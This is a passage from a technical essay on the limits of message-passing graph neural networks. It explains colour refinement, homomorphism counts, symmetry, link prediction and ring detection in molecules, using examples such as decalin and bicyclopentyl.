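Every atom of decalin and bicyclopentyl is on a ring, so an atom classifier makes no mistake on this pair. Inserting a CH₂ group, $x$, into the central bond of each molecule produces a failure for atoms too. Decalin becomes bicyclo[4.4.1]undecane and bicyclopentyl becomes dicyclopentylmethane, both C₁₁H₂₀. The exchange of partners works as before, so $x$ gets the same colour in both molecules, although it lies on two seven-membered rings in the first and on no ring in the second. A global readout after each layer does not help, because the two molecules have equally many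 atoms of every colour. Such a readout could separate dicyclopropylmethane from its larger double cover by size alone.

### Equal colours force equal embeddings

If two nodes $v$ and $w$, in the same graph or in different graphs, have the same colour after $t$ rounds of colour refinement, then any message-passing network, whatever its weights, gives them the same embedding after $t$ layers.

The proof is the same induction as in the previous section, with colours in place of computation trees. At $t=0$, equal colours mean equal inputs. HASH never gives one colour to two different inputs, so if $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t$ rounds, they had the same colour and the same multiset of neighbour colours after $t-1$ rounds. By the claim for $t-1$, nodes with the same colour at that round have the same embedding, so AGG and UPD return the same results for $v$ and $w$.

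Each node's embedding is therefore a function of its colour, $h_v^{(t)}=\varphi_t(c_v^{(t)})$. Training determines $\varphi_t$ but does not affect the colours. If two graphs have equal colour counts, the readout receives the same multiset of embeddings for both and returns the same vector.

Two groups published this bound in October 2018. Xu and colleagues proved it for whole graphs, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved it for single nodes. The bound also covers attention networks, which weight each neighbour's message by a number computed from the two nodes' embeddings. AGG takes both embeddings as input, so it can include this weighting.

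The colour after $t$ rounds contains the same information as the computation tree of depth $t$, but is much faster to compute. The tree usually grows exponentially with depth, whereas a good implementation of colour refinement finds the final colours of a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges in time proportional to $(n+m)\log n$.

### Networks that reach the limit

Xu and colleagues proved that a network reaches this bound if it has enough layers and AGG, UPD and the readout are all injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Each layer then distinguishes the same inputs as HASH, so the induction also works in the opposite direction, showing that nodes with different colours get different embeddings.

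Making AGG injective is harder, since it has to compress a multiset of any size into one vector. A sum can do this if the colours have suitable codes. In decalin no atom has more than three neighbours, so if colours D, E and F have codes 1, 4 and 16, the sum is a base-4 number whose digits count the neighbours of each colour. Atom 1 has neighbours D, E, E and receives $1+4+4=9$. Atom 2 has neighbours D and F and receives 17, and atom 3 has neighbours E and F and receives 20. Each sum can be decoded uniquely. For example, $9=1+2\cdot4$ means one D and two E's. A multilayer perceptron can then turn the sums into codes for the next round.

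The update must also include the node's own colour. The GIN multiplies the node's own code by $1+\epsilon$, and the propanol example showed that two different atoms can get the same value when $\epsilon=0$. An irrational $\epsilon$ prevents such collisions. If two nodes have different own codes, their terms with $\epsilon$ differ by an irrational number, while all the other terms differ by a whole number, so the totals cannot be equal. Xu and colleagues note that only somewhat contrived graphs need this precaution, and the version with $\epsilon=0$ did slightly better on their test sets.

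Morris and colleagues proved a similar result in 2018 for a simpler layer without a multilayer perceptron, $\sigma\big(W_1h_v+W_2\sum_u h_u\big)$. For every labelled graph, some choice of weights reproduces its colouring exactly in every round. Together, the two theorems justify calling the limit exact for what suitable weights can represent.

Averaging and taking the maximum fall short of the limit. Suppose a layer receives only the elements of the neighbouring atoms, carbon (C) or oxygen (O). In ethanol, the carbon next to the oxygen has the neighbours C and O. The central carbon has C, C and O in isopropanol, and C, C, O and O in acetone hydrate. The maximum shows only which elements occur, so it is the same for all three. The mean gives their proportions, so it separates isopropanol from the other two but cannot separate ethanol from acetone hydrate. A sum with one slot per element counts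 the atoms of each element, so it separates all three.

Xu and colleagues showed more generally that, if a suitable function is first applied to each element, the mean separates two multisets exactly when their elements occur in different proportions, and the maximum separates them exactly when their sets of distinct elements differ. They also showed that a single matrix followed by ReLU cannot always replace the multilayer perceptron. If the inputs are positive numbers, for instance, ReLU$(Wx)$ is proportional to $x$, so the multisets {1, 4} and {2, 3} give the same sum for every $W$.

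In Xu and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the difference was largest where the nodes had no informative features. On two datasets of Reddit discussion graphs, every node had the same input. The GIN classified 92.4% of graphs correctly on the dataset with two classes and 57.5% on the one with five, while networks with a mean got exactly 50% and 20%, the same as guessing. With node degrees as inputs, a network with a mean and a multilayer perceptron reached 71.2% and 41.3%. Xu and colleagues point out that a mean is as powerful as a sum if node features are varied and rarely repeat. The carbon atoms in a molecule have far less varied features than this requires.

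The choice between mean, maximum and sum aggregation affects how far a network falls short of colour refinement, but even the best choice gives $x$ the same embedding in both molecules.

### How large the vectors must be

The simplest way to make a sum injective is to give every colour its own slot in the vector. The sum then lists how often each colour occurs. But a graph with $n$ nodes can have $n$ colours, so the vectors need up to $n$ entries, which can be far more than the few hundred usual in practice. The early constructions had this problem. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test with Graph Neural Networks* that the construction of Xu and colleagues also needs a number of weights that can be exponential in $n$. The construction of Morris and colleagues needs fewer weights, they report, but different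 ones for each graph.

Aamand and colleagues replace the slots with short random codes. Each colour gets a string of random bits whose length is proportional to $\log n$, and each node adds up its neighbours' strings. In any one position, two different multisets give different sums with a probability of at least one half, so a collision in all positions is very unlikely. A ReLU network then hashes the sum into a new colour. Storing a random string for every possible colour would again take too many weights, so the network computes the strings with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a few truly random bits into many. The number of weights then grows only as a power of $\log n$, but the network has a small probability of error. Aamand and colleagues also proved that messages cannot be shorter than a constant times $\log n$ bits, so their message length is about as small as possible.

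A single number per node can be enough for a message-passing network to match colour refinement. Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, prove this for any non-polynomial activation function that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The sigmoid function qualifies, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. They credit the result to Amir and colleagues, who proved it a year earlier with a more technical argument.

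Their proof starts by encoding the input colours as $\sqrt2,\sqrt3,\sqrt5$ and so on. These numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a combination of them with integer coefficients is zero only if all the coefficients are zero. A sum such as $2\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ therefore determines how many times each number went into it. In each layer, a node multiplies its own number by $n$ and adds its neighbours' numbers. Since it has fewer than $n$ neighbours, only its own number has a coefficient of at least $n$, so the total determines both the node's colour and those of its neighbours. The layer then multiplies the total by a constant $\gamma$ and applies the activation function. For all but countably many values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the distinct results are again linearly independent, so the next layer can repeat the procedure.

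Bravo and colleagues tested a simplified version of this network with 50 random values of $\gamma$ on two collections of 300 random graphs, with 50 to 250 nodes each. More than 40 of the 50 values reproduced the colouring on every graph in a collection. Although a single real number can hold unlimited information, the computation needs enough digits. In tests on graphs of up to 3,000 nodes, the required number of bits grew roughly as $\log n$, which fits the lower bound of Aamand and colleagues. A single number with enough digits therefore carries everything that message passing can find out about a node. Wider embeddings can at most make this information easier to learn, so their width is not what keeps a network from recognising rings.

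### How many rounds it takes, and on which graphs it works

Each round adds at least one colour until the grouping stops changing, and a graph with $n$ nodes has at most $n$ colours, so the grouping is final after at most $n-1$ rounds. Sandra Kiefer and Brendan McKay showed in 2020 that infinitely many graphs need all $n-1$ rounds. Most graphs need far fewer, and decalin reaches its final groups after two. Long chains need many rounds for their size. In a chain of 20 carbons, each round separates one more pair of atoms by distance from the nearest end, so the final colouring takes nine rounds, of which a five-layer network carries out only five.

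Comparing two graphs with $n$ nodes each takes at most about $n$ rounds, because as long as their colour counts agree, the two graphs have the same colours, so at most $n$ between them. Comparing one node from each graph can take longer, because once the counts differ, the graphs may have up to $2n$ colours between them, and the two nodes may be among the last to separate. This is why Krebs and Verbitsky's bound for two nodes was $2n-1$ levels of the tree.

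The test always tells a tree apart from a different graph, whether or not that graph is also a tree. Molecules without rings are trees, so colour refinement never confuses two different ones.

The test also succeeds on almost all graphs if a coin toss decides whether an edge joins each pair of nodes. László Babai and Luděk Kučera showed in 1979 that the proportion of such graphs on which the test fails shrinks exponentially as the number of nodes grows. This result offers limited reassurance about detecting rings in molecules, because coin-toss graphs have a very different structure. In a coin-toss graph, a node has an edge to about half of the other nodes, and two neighbours have about a quarter of all nodes as common neighbours. Almost surely, every edge lies on many triangles, so every node and edge belongs to a ring. In a molecule, an atom seldom has more than four neighbours, and many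 pieces of the structure are identical.

Colour refinement fails most clearly on regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree. If the inputs are also equal, all nodes have the same colour in every round. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of two molecules with the formula C₂₀H₂₀. Dodecahedrane is a cage of twelve five-membered rings, while decaprismane consists of two stacked ten-membered rings, with each atom bonded to its counterpart in the other ring. Each carbon in both molecules has three carbon neighbours, so colour refinement gives every carbon in the two skeletons the same colour. Including the hydrogens does not help, because each carbon has exactly one, so all the carbons still share one colour and all the hydrogens share another. Morris and colleagues (2018) mention a smaller case, a graph made up of a separate triangle and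 four-membered ring, whose seven nodes all have the same colour.

### Counting trees

The limit can also be described without colours, by counting homomorphisms. A homomorphism from a graph $T$ to a graph $G$ maps each node of $T$ to a node of $G$ so that neighbours go to neighbours. Several nodes of $T$ may go to the same node of $G$. If $T$ is a single node, the number of homomorphisms is the number of nodes in $G$. If $T$ is a single edge, it is twice the number of edges, and if $T$ is a star with $k$ leaves, it is the sum of the $k$-th powers of the degrees. For stars with two and three leaves, the counts are 50 and 118 in both decalin and bicyclopentyl.

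Zdeněk Dvořák proved in 2010 that two graphs have the same colour counts in every round exactly when every tree has equally many homomorphisms into both. Holger Dell, Martin Grohe and Gaurav Rattan gave another proof in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (2018). One half of the equivalence is easy to see, because a message-passing computation can count these maps. Let $T$ have a root from which the smaller trees $T_1,\dots,T_k$ hang. The number of homomorphisms that send the root to $v$ is

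$$\hom_v(T)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{u\in N(v)}\hom_u(T_i).$$

Counting for each branch takes only a sum over the neighbours of $v$, so the colour of $v$ determines the counts. Conversely, the counts for stars of all sizes are the power sums of the degrees, which determine how many nodes have each degree. The counts for larger trees similarly determine the results of later rounds.

A ring is the simplest connected pattern that is not a tree, and tree counts do not determine ring counts, whatever the ring's length. A tree with $m$ edges has $n\,d^m$ homomorphisms into a regular graph with $n$ nodes of degree $d$, because the root can go to any node and each further node of the tree has $d$ choices. Two separate rings of length $k$ have $2k$ nodes of degree 2 in total, as does one ring of length $2k$, so every tree with $m$ edges has $2k\cdot 2^m$ homomorphisms into each graph. A homomorphism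 from a ring of length $k$ is a walk of $k$ steps that returns to its start. Each node in the two short rings has two such walks that have no counterpart in the long ring, one around the ring in each direction. For $k=3$, there are 12 homomorphisms from a triangle into the two triangles and none into the hexagon.

The version for single nodes counts the homomorphisms that send the root of a tree to a given node. Two nodes have the same colour in every round exactly when these counts are equal for every rooted tree. In the 16-node graph of the previous section, a rooted tree with $m$ edges has $3^m$ such homomorphisms for every node, including the central node, which lies on no ring.

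### A logic that looks only at neighbours

Graded modal logic describes the limit through the statements about a node that a network can check. The logic's basic statements are about the node's own features, such as "this atom is a carbon". Larger statements combine smaller ones with "and", "or" and "not", or have the form "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy $\psi$", where $\psi$ is itself a statement of the logic. An example is "at least one neighbour is an oxygen that has at least two carbon neighbours".

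A network can evaluate such a statement step by step. Each part of the statement has its own entry in a node's vector, equal to 1 if that part is true at the node and 0 if it is false. For "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy $\psi$", the layer adds up the neighbours' entries for $\psi$, subtracts $N-1$, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Nested statements need one layer per level of nesting.

Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) that the converse holds within first-order logic, whose formulas can refer to any nodes with "there is" and "for all" and can state which nodes are neighbours. If one fixed message-passing network without global readouts computes a first-order property of nodes on all graphs, then some formula of graded modal logic expresses that property.

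"Lies on a triangle" is a first-order property:

$$\exists y\,\exists z\ \big(E(x,y)\wedge E(y,z)\wedge E(z,x)\big),$$

where $E(x,y)$ means that $x$ and $y$ are neighbours. The last condition compares the third node with the first. Graded modal logic has no way to do this, since each of its statements moves on to a neighbour and keeps no reference to the node it came from. To prove that no clever rewording helps, compare a triangle with a hexagon, both without features. Each basic statement has the same truth value at all nine nodes. If that is true of $\psi$, then either both neighbours of every node satisfy $\psi$ or neither does, so "at least $N$ neighbours satisfy $\psi$" also has the same truth value at all nine. By induction, no statement of the logic separates the triangle from the hexagon. By the theorem, no message-passing network computes "lies on a triangle".

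Barceló and colleagues also studied networks with a global readout after each layer. These can compute every property that first-order logic can express with only two variables and with counting phrases such as "there are at least $N$ nodes". The formulas may reuse the variables, but describing a triangle takes three at the same time. Two triangles and one hexagon show that these networks cannot detect triangles, because both graphs have six nodes and every node has the same colour. A single triangle and a hexagon would not show this, because a readout can separate them by size.

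No first-order formula can express "lies on some ring" when the ring's length is unlimited. By a theorem of Haim Gaifman, every first-order formula about a node has a fixed radius $r$, and if two nodes of the same graph have identical surroundings up to distance $r$, the formula is true at both or at neither. In a graph made of a ring and a separate chain, both much longer than $r$, a node on the ring and a node in the middle of the chain have identical surroundings up to that distance. The formula therefore cannot distinguish them, although only the first is on a ring.

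This does not yet rule out a network, because the theorem of Barceló and colleagues applies only to first-order properties, and networks can compute some properties that are not first-order. For example, a single layer can check whether an atom has more oxygen than nitrogen neighbours by subtracting one count from the other. For membership in a ring of any length, the proof must use the colours themselves. In every round, the atom $x$ has the same colour in bicyclo[4.4.1]undecane as in dicyclopentylmethane, so every message-passing network, with any number of layers, misclassifies it in one of the two.

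## Symmetric nodes and nodes that only look alike

The six carbons of benzene are equivalent by symmetry, so a network should give them equal embeddings. It could only distinguish them by how the atoms are numbered. A message-passing network also gives the atom $x$ the same embedding in bicyclo[4.4.1]undecane and in dicyclopentylmethane, but this is a mistake, because $x$ is on a ring only in the first molecule. A more expressive network can separate nodes that only look alike, but no equivariant network can separate symmetric nodes.

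### Automorphisms

An automorphism of a graph is a renumbering of its nodes that preserves each node's input features and which pairs of nodes share an edge. Two nodes are symmetric if some automorphism sends one to the other, and all the nodes symmetric to a given node form its orbit. In toluene, with the methyl carbon as atom 1 and the ring carbons as atoms 2 to 7, the only automorphism that moves any atom swaps atom 3 with atom 7 and atom 4 with atom 6. The orbits are {1}, {2}, {3, 7}, {4, 6} and {5}, and the last three are the positions that chemists call ortho, meta and para.

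Existing software finds automorphisms quickly enough for everyday use on molecules. *SymDrift* (2026), a paper on generating molecular structures, colours each atom by its element, degree, charge, hydrogen count and several other attributes, then finds the automorphisms with the program nauty.

Now let $f$ be any equivariant function that assigns an output $f(G)_v$ to every node $v$ of a graph $G$. Equivariance means that for every renumbering $\sigma$,

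$$f(\sigma\cdot G)_{\sigma(v)}=f(G)_v.$$

If $\sigma$ is an automorphism, then $\sigma\cdot G=G$, and the equation becomes $f(G)_{\sigma(v)}=f(G)_v$. Symmetric nodes therefore always get the same output.

The proof does not depend on layers, weights or neighbours, so the result holds for a network of any design and for an exact quantum-mechanical calculation. In *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) state more generally that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetries of its input. They call this Curie's principle, after Pierre Curie, who wrote in 1894 that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects.

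### Equal colours without symmetry

Colour refinement is equivariant, so symmetric nodes have the same colour in every round. The converse fails in the 16-node graph, where all nodes have the same colour but fall into four orbits. The centre is one orbit, and its three neighbours form another. In each block, the two nodes adjacent to the centre's neighbour lie on one triangle each, and the remaining two lie on two triangles each. Across the three blocks, the first kind form an orbit of six nodes, and so do the second. An automorphism sends rings to rings of the same length, so it cannot map a node to one on a different number of triangles, or the centre to a node on a ring.

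The 16 embeddings are equal because of a symmetry of the unrolled tree, which is the graph's universal cover. Every node in the cover has three neighbours, and for any two nodes, some automorphism of the cover carries one to the other. The graph itself has only 6 × 4³ = 384 automorphisms, because there are six ways to permute the three blocks and four ways to rearrange each block internally. All of them fix the centre.

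Two nodes in a connected graph look alike, meaning they have the same colour in every round, exactly when an automorphism of the universal cover sends a copy of one to a copy of the other. Every automorphism of the graph gives rise to automorphisms of the cover, but the cover often has others. Nodes can look alike without being symmetric only if the graph contains a ring, because a graph with no rings is its own universal cover.

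Researchers who study biological networks describe this distinction with fibrations, the maps between directed graphs that Boldi and Vigna used for anonymous processors. A fibration maps a graph onto a smaller one so that each edge ending at a node of the smaller graph corresponds to exactly one edge ending at each node that maps to it. *Fibration symmetry-breaking supports functional transitions in a brain network engaged in language* (2024) defines the symmetry fibration as the one that merges two nodes exactly when their input trees match, and notes that a graph may have more symmetries of this kind than automorphisms. If we treat each edge of the 16-node graph as a pair of opposite arrows, the symmetry fibration merges all its nodes into one node with three loops.

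The gap between symmetric nodes and nodes that only look alike can be wider in directed networks. According to *Fibration symmetries uncover the building blocks of biological networks* (2020), fibrations depend only on the links that enter a node, while automorphisms must also preserve the outgoing links. Adding an outgoing link to one of two symmetric nodes can therefore destroy the automorphism but leave their input trees equal. In undirected networks the two groupings coincide more often than not, though *Fibration symmetries and cluster synchronization in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2023), a study of a worm's nervous system, gives an example where they differ. *The Role of Fibration Symmetries in Geometric Deep Learning* (Velarde, Parra and colleagues, 2024) brings fibrations into the theory of neural networks that respect symmetries.

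### Symmetric nodes agree on ring membership

If $v$ lies on a ring and $\sigma$ is an automorphism, then $\sigma$ maps that ring to a ring through $\sigma(v)$. Symmetric nodes are therefore either all on rings or all off them, so the equivariance theorem never forces a wrong answer about an atom's ring membership. Ring membership is redundant in the list of atom attributes in *SymDrift*, because every renumbering that preserves the bonds also preserves it.

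Bonds need a further argument, because a bond classifier receives only the embeddings of the two end atoms. Suppose a network gives two atoms the same embedding only if they are symmetric, and the ends of two bonds have matching embeddings. The bonds need not be symmetric, since different automorphisms may match the two pairs of ends. Even so, either both bonds are bridges or both lie on rings.

To prove this, apply an automorphism to the second bond so that both bonds start at the same atom $u$. Their other ends, $v$ and $w$, are symmetric. Assume that $uv$ is a bridge and $uw$ is on a ring. Deleting all bridges splits the molecule into groups of atoms, and the bridges connect these groups in a tree. Atoms $u$ and $w$ are in the same group, and $v$ is in a neighbouring one. An automorphism $\sigma$ that sends $v$ to $w$ therefore sends $v$'s group to $u$'s group.

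The longest paths in a tree all share one midpoint. Every automorphism fixes this midpoint, so $\sigma$ preserves each group's distance from it. Two neighbouring groups are equally far from the midpoint only if it lies on the bridge between them. In that case $\sigma$ reverses the bridge $uv$ and sends $v$ to $u$ rather than $w$, which contradicts the assumption.

A network that treated atoms or bonds as identical only when they are truly symmetric could therefore classify every atom and bond correctly. It would also distinguish the central bond of decalin from that of bicyclopentyl, because no renumbering of the atoms turns one molecule into the other. The failures on ring membership come from symmetries that the unrolled tree has and the molecule lacks, not from equivariance.

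When nodes are symmetric, a network may be unable to determine the length of the ring an edge lies on. *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (Shao, Käfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triangular prism, which has two triangles and three edges connecting their corresponding corners. All six nodes are symmetric, but no automorphism exchanges a triangle edge with a connecting edge. Any equivariant network gives all six nodes the same embedding, so a classifier that receives only the embeddings of an edge's two ends cannot determine whether the edge lies on a triangle. This example does not affect ring membership, because all nine edges lie on a ring.

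An ordinary network does no better on the prism if it attaches the vectors to edges and passes messages between edges that share an end. Each edge shares an end with four others, so all nine edges keep the same vector. Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, proves more generally that colour refinement on edges can separate two graphs only if colour refinement on nodes can.

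### Links in a hexagon

True symmetry does cause failures in link prediction, the task of estimating whether two nodes have or should have an edge between them. Link prediction is typically used to recommend friends or predict which proteins interact. A common method, the graph autoencoder, computes one embedding $z_i$ for every node and scores a pair from its two embeddings, for instance by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$.

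In a hexagon without features, all six nodes are symmetric and have the same embedding $z$, so every pair gets the same score. Of the 15 pairs, 6 are neighbours, 6 are two steps apart and 3 are opposite each other. The best constant answer is "no link", which is right for 9 pairs and wrong for all 6 edges.

The equivariance theorem covers all equivariant networks, so a more expressive one does not help here. *Labeling Trick* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that even a network that separates all non-symmetric nodes cannot make up for scoring pairs from separately computed embeddings. In its example, two hexagons in a graph contain the symmetric nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$, one in each. A third node $v_1$ shares a hexagon and a neighbour with $v_2$ but not with $v_3$. The pairs $(v_1,v_2)$ and $(v_1,v_3)$ still get the same score, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ have the same embedding.

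Equivariance alone does not require these scores to be equal. An automorphism that sends $v_2$ to $v_3$ also moves $v_1$, so the two pairs are not symmetric, and an equivariant function of pairs may give them different scores. The autoencoder loses the difference because it computes each embedding without reference to the other node of the pair. It cannot count common neighbours, a standard way to recommend friends. On ogbl-ppa, a benchmark network of proteins, Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that ranking pairs by their number of common neighbours placed 27.6% of the true links near the top, while a GCN alone placed 18.7% there.

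### The labelling trick

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to mark the pair before running the network. The two nodes get the extra input 1, and all other nodes get 0. The network then computes embeddings on the marked graph, and the score depends on the embeddings of the two marked nodes. In the hexagon, a GIN sum with $\epsilon=0$, no small network and the marks as its only input gives a marked node the following values:

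| Pair | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 2 | 5 |
| Two steps apart | 1 | 4 |
| Opposite | 1 | 3 |

Both marked nodes have the same value in each case, and two layers are enough to separate the three kinds of pair. The marks in effect give each marked node its distance from the other.

Other markings work too, if they set the chosen nodes apart from the rest and do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. The second condition keeps the scores equivariant, so symmetric pairs still get equal scores. Giving every node its own identifier would also separate neighbours from opposites, but two neighbouring pairs in the same hexagon could get different scores, and the network would have to learn from examples that they are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a network separates all non-symmetric nodes, adding marks lets it separate all non-symmetric pairs.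 For ordinary message passing, they prove only that marks separate many additional pairs in sparse graphs without features.

The trick takes a lot of computation because each pair needs its own marked graph and its own run of the network. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs and needs a run for each, while an autoencoder would need only one run. SEAL reduces the computation by keeping only the nodes within a few steps of the pair, and labels each of them by its distances to the two ends. In the 2020 experiments, SEAL ranked 48.8% of the true links of ogbl-ppa near the top, compared with 16.6% to 26.1% for networks without marks. On ogbl-ddi, a very dense network of drug interactions, SEAL did worse, with 30.6% compared with 37.1% to 62.3% for networks without marks.

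Lachi, Ferrini and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks*, built a benchmark of 1,400 small graphs for this problem. Each graph contains two pairs of nodes that are not symmetric as pairs but whose ends have the same colours. After training to push the embeddings of the two pairs apart, four networks that score a pair from its nodes' separate embeddings distinguished none of the test cases, as the theory requires. A method that also adds up the embeddings of common neighbours distinguished 75%, and SEAL distinguished 97%. Because the benchmark selects pairs by colour, it includes both symmetric ends and ends that only look alike.

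Lachi and colleagues' measure of a graph's symmetry has the same ambiguity. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $k$ orbits, the measure is $1-(k-1)/(n-1)$, which is 0 if no two nodes are symmetric and 1 if all are. Because orbits are slow to compute in large graphs, they count colours instead. The 16-node graph has four orbits, so its true value is 0.8, but it has only one colour, so counting colours gives 1.

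On twelve real datasets, this estimate ranged from 0.01 to 0.67. SEAL came first on the six most symmetric datasets, and on the five most symmetric, no network with separate embeddings placed in the top three. On GRQ, SEAL's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by each true link's rank) was 56.7 out of 100, and the GCN's was 6.9. On Cora, one of the least symmetric datasets, a plain autoencoder scored 18.3 and SEAL scored 10.7. The symmetric datasets are also relatively small, and at least one has no node features, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference.

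Shao and colleagues went further in 2026 by adding randomness. Their network drops nodes and edges at random, more often where many of them look alike, and adds noise to the inputs. It outperformed SEAL and every other method they tested on seven standard datasets, but the gains did not closely follow the amount of symmetry. The score rose by 19.5 points on Pubmed, where only a moderate share of edges look alike, and by 4.3 on ogbl-collab, where the share was highest. The network also uses the common neighbours of each pair, so the experiments on real data do not isolate the effect of the randomness. On synthetic graphs, removing either random component clearly lowered scores when many edges looked alike.

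### Choosing one of several equivalent nodes

Marks cannot help when the task is to choose among symmetric nodes. Turning benzene into chlorobenzene means attaching a chlorine to one of six equivalent carbons. An equivariant network gives all six carbons the same score, so it can recommend all of them or none, but not just one. This problem arises in drug design, where chemists replace part of a molecule while trying to preserve its biological effect. *Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2024) introduces two test sets, one of them based on such a design task, for networks that satisfy a weaker condition than equivariance.

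Leader election fails for the same reason. In a ring of identical processors, every processor is symmetric to every other, so a deterministic program makes either all of them leaders or none. The ring's symmetry is enough to show this, without a comparison to a covering graph.

Another example is finding a largest independent set, where an independent set is a set of nodes in which no two are neighbours. A hexagon has two largest independent sets, each made of three alternating nodes. An equivariant function must select all six nodes or none, and neither choice is a largest independent set. Both correct answers have less symmetry than the hexagon, and nothing about the graph distinguishes them. Ring membership is different because the graph determines a single right answer, which has all of the graph's symmetries.

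Random numbers can distinguish symmetric nodes. Suppose the nodes of the hexagon are assigned 0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 in order, and a node joins the set if its number exceeds those of both neighbours. One message-passing layer that takes a maximum can apply this rule. The second and fifth nodes join, and adding any other node would put two neighbours in the set. The result is valid, although the largest valid set has three nodes.

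Kaba and Ravanbakhsh point out two drawbacks of adding noise to the inputs. The network respects the symmetry only on average over many draws, and a network whose outputs change gradually with its inputs needs a lot of noise. If $\phi$ is an equivariant network whose output changes by at most $k$ times the change in its input, then

$$\lVert g\,\phi(x)-\phi(x)\rVert\le k\,\lVert g\,x-x\rVert$$

for every renumbering $g$. With $k=10$, for instance, noise that makes the input differ from its renumbered version by 0.01 can make the output differ from its own renumbered version by at most 0.1. Stronger noise allows larger differences but may harm generalisation.

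Kaba and Ravanbakhsh instead propose relaxing equivariance. Rotating the hexagon by one position leaves the graph unchanged, so a deterministic network returns the same three alternating nodes. Equivariance requires the answer to rotate to the other three nodes, which is a contradiction. Relaxed equivariance requires the answer to rotate only up to a symmetry of the input. The rotation is itself such a symmetry, so the network may keep its choice. They derived linear layers that satisfy this condition but did not test them experimentally.

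*Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the symmetry requirement to a probability distribution over answers. For the hexagon, a suitable distribution gives each of the two alternating sets a probability of one half. Rotating the hexagon swaps the two sets and leaves the distribution unchanged, yet each sample is a usable answer. Lawrence and colleagues report that their method significantly improved models that generate graphs, graph autoencoders and models of magnetic spins on a lattice. None of these methods adds information about the graph. Random inputs can also let a network detect rings, but they do so by acting as identifiers.

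### Atoms in three dimensions

Many chemical networks take the atoms' coordinates as input, usually as distances between all atoms within some cutoff. With distances, two rounds of message passing among three atoms determine the angles of their triangle, and larger cutoffs usually separate structures that look alike from their nearest neighbours alone. But in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022) constructed pairs of different structures, some of them chemically plausible, that message passing with distances cannot separate at any cutoff. The two structures exchange certain distances so that each atom keeps the same collection of them. Angles separate these pairs, but very symmetric arrangements can defeat networks that use angles as well. In *Rotation-Invariant Machine Learning for Highly Symmetric Molecular Configurations*,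 Bolton, Karella and colleagues (2026) placed two circles of atoms around a central atom and tested whether networks could determine in which of two orientations the circles' atoms were closer together. A model with coarse angular resolution failed on arrangements with fourfold symmetry. Finer resolution solved most cases, but the finer model and EquiformerV3, a network that keeps track of directions, both failed with three atoms on the inner circle and four on the outer. Adding a term to the model solved this case too, but did not measurably improve its predictions of the energies and forces of methane.

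## Which ring properties message passing can and cannot compute

If colour refinement gives two graphs the same colours but the graphs differ in some ring property, no message-passing network can compute that property. To show that a network can compute a property, it is enough to describe one that does. For example, a network can count a molecule's independent rings exactly, but it cannot reliably determine which atoms are in rings.

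### Counting independent rings

A connected graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has $m-n+1$ independent rings. A spanning tree uses $n-1$ of the edges. Each remaining edge closes one ring with the tree path between its ends, and every other ring is a combination of these. Naphthalene has 10 carbons and 11 bonds between them, so it has two independent rings. Its ten-carbon outline combines the two hexagons and leaves out the bond they share. Cubane, a cube of eight carbons with 12 bonds between them, has $12-8+1=5$ independent rings. A cube has six faces, but the sixth is a combination of the other five.

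Message passing can compute this number because it depends only on the degrees. Adding up all degrees counts each edge twice, so

$$m-n+1=1+\sum_v\Big(\frac{d_v}{2}-1\Big).$$

If every atom's input is 1, one GIN layer can compute each degree $d_v$ and map it to $d_v/2-1$. A sum readout adds these values, and a final step adds 1. In decalin, the two carbons shared by both hexagons have degree 3 and contribute 1/2 each, while the other eight have degree 2 and contribute 0. The sum is 1, so the network returns 2, which matches the number of independent rings, $11-10+1$. Bicyclopentyl also has 10 atoms, 11 bonds and the same degrees, so the network correctly returns 2 for it too, even though it cannot tell the two molecules apart.

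A connected graph has a ring exactly when $m\ge n$. A mean readout is enough to detect this, because the mean of $d_v/2-1$ is $(m-n)/n$, which is negative only if there is no ring. Counting independent rings requires a sum readout. Dicyclopropylmethane has $8-7+1=2$ independent rings and its connected double cover from the earlier example has $16-14+1=3$, but every colour makes up the same proportion of the atoms in both, so a mean readout returns the same vector for each.

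The formula assumes that the graph is connected. With $c$ separate components, the number of independent rings is $m-n+c$, and message passing cannot determine $c$. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six nodes and six edges, and without features all twelve nodes have the same colour in every round. The formula for connected graphs gives $6-6+1=1$ for both, but the triangles are two independent rings. No readout can give the two graphs different answers, because it receives the same six embeddings from both. For the same reason, message passing cannot determine whether a graph is connected.

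This problem can arise in molecular datasets that store a salt as one graph with a component for each ion. Sodium benzoate has ten non-hydrogen atoms and nine bonds between them, so the formula gives $9-10+1=0$, although benzoate contains a benzene ring.

### Removing loose ends

Message passing can still determine whether a graph has any ring at all, connected or not, if it has enough layers. Every node starts with the value 1. In each round, a node keeps the value 1 only if at least two of its neighbours have it:

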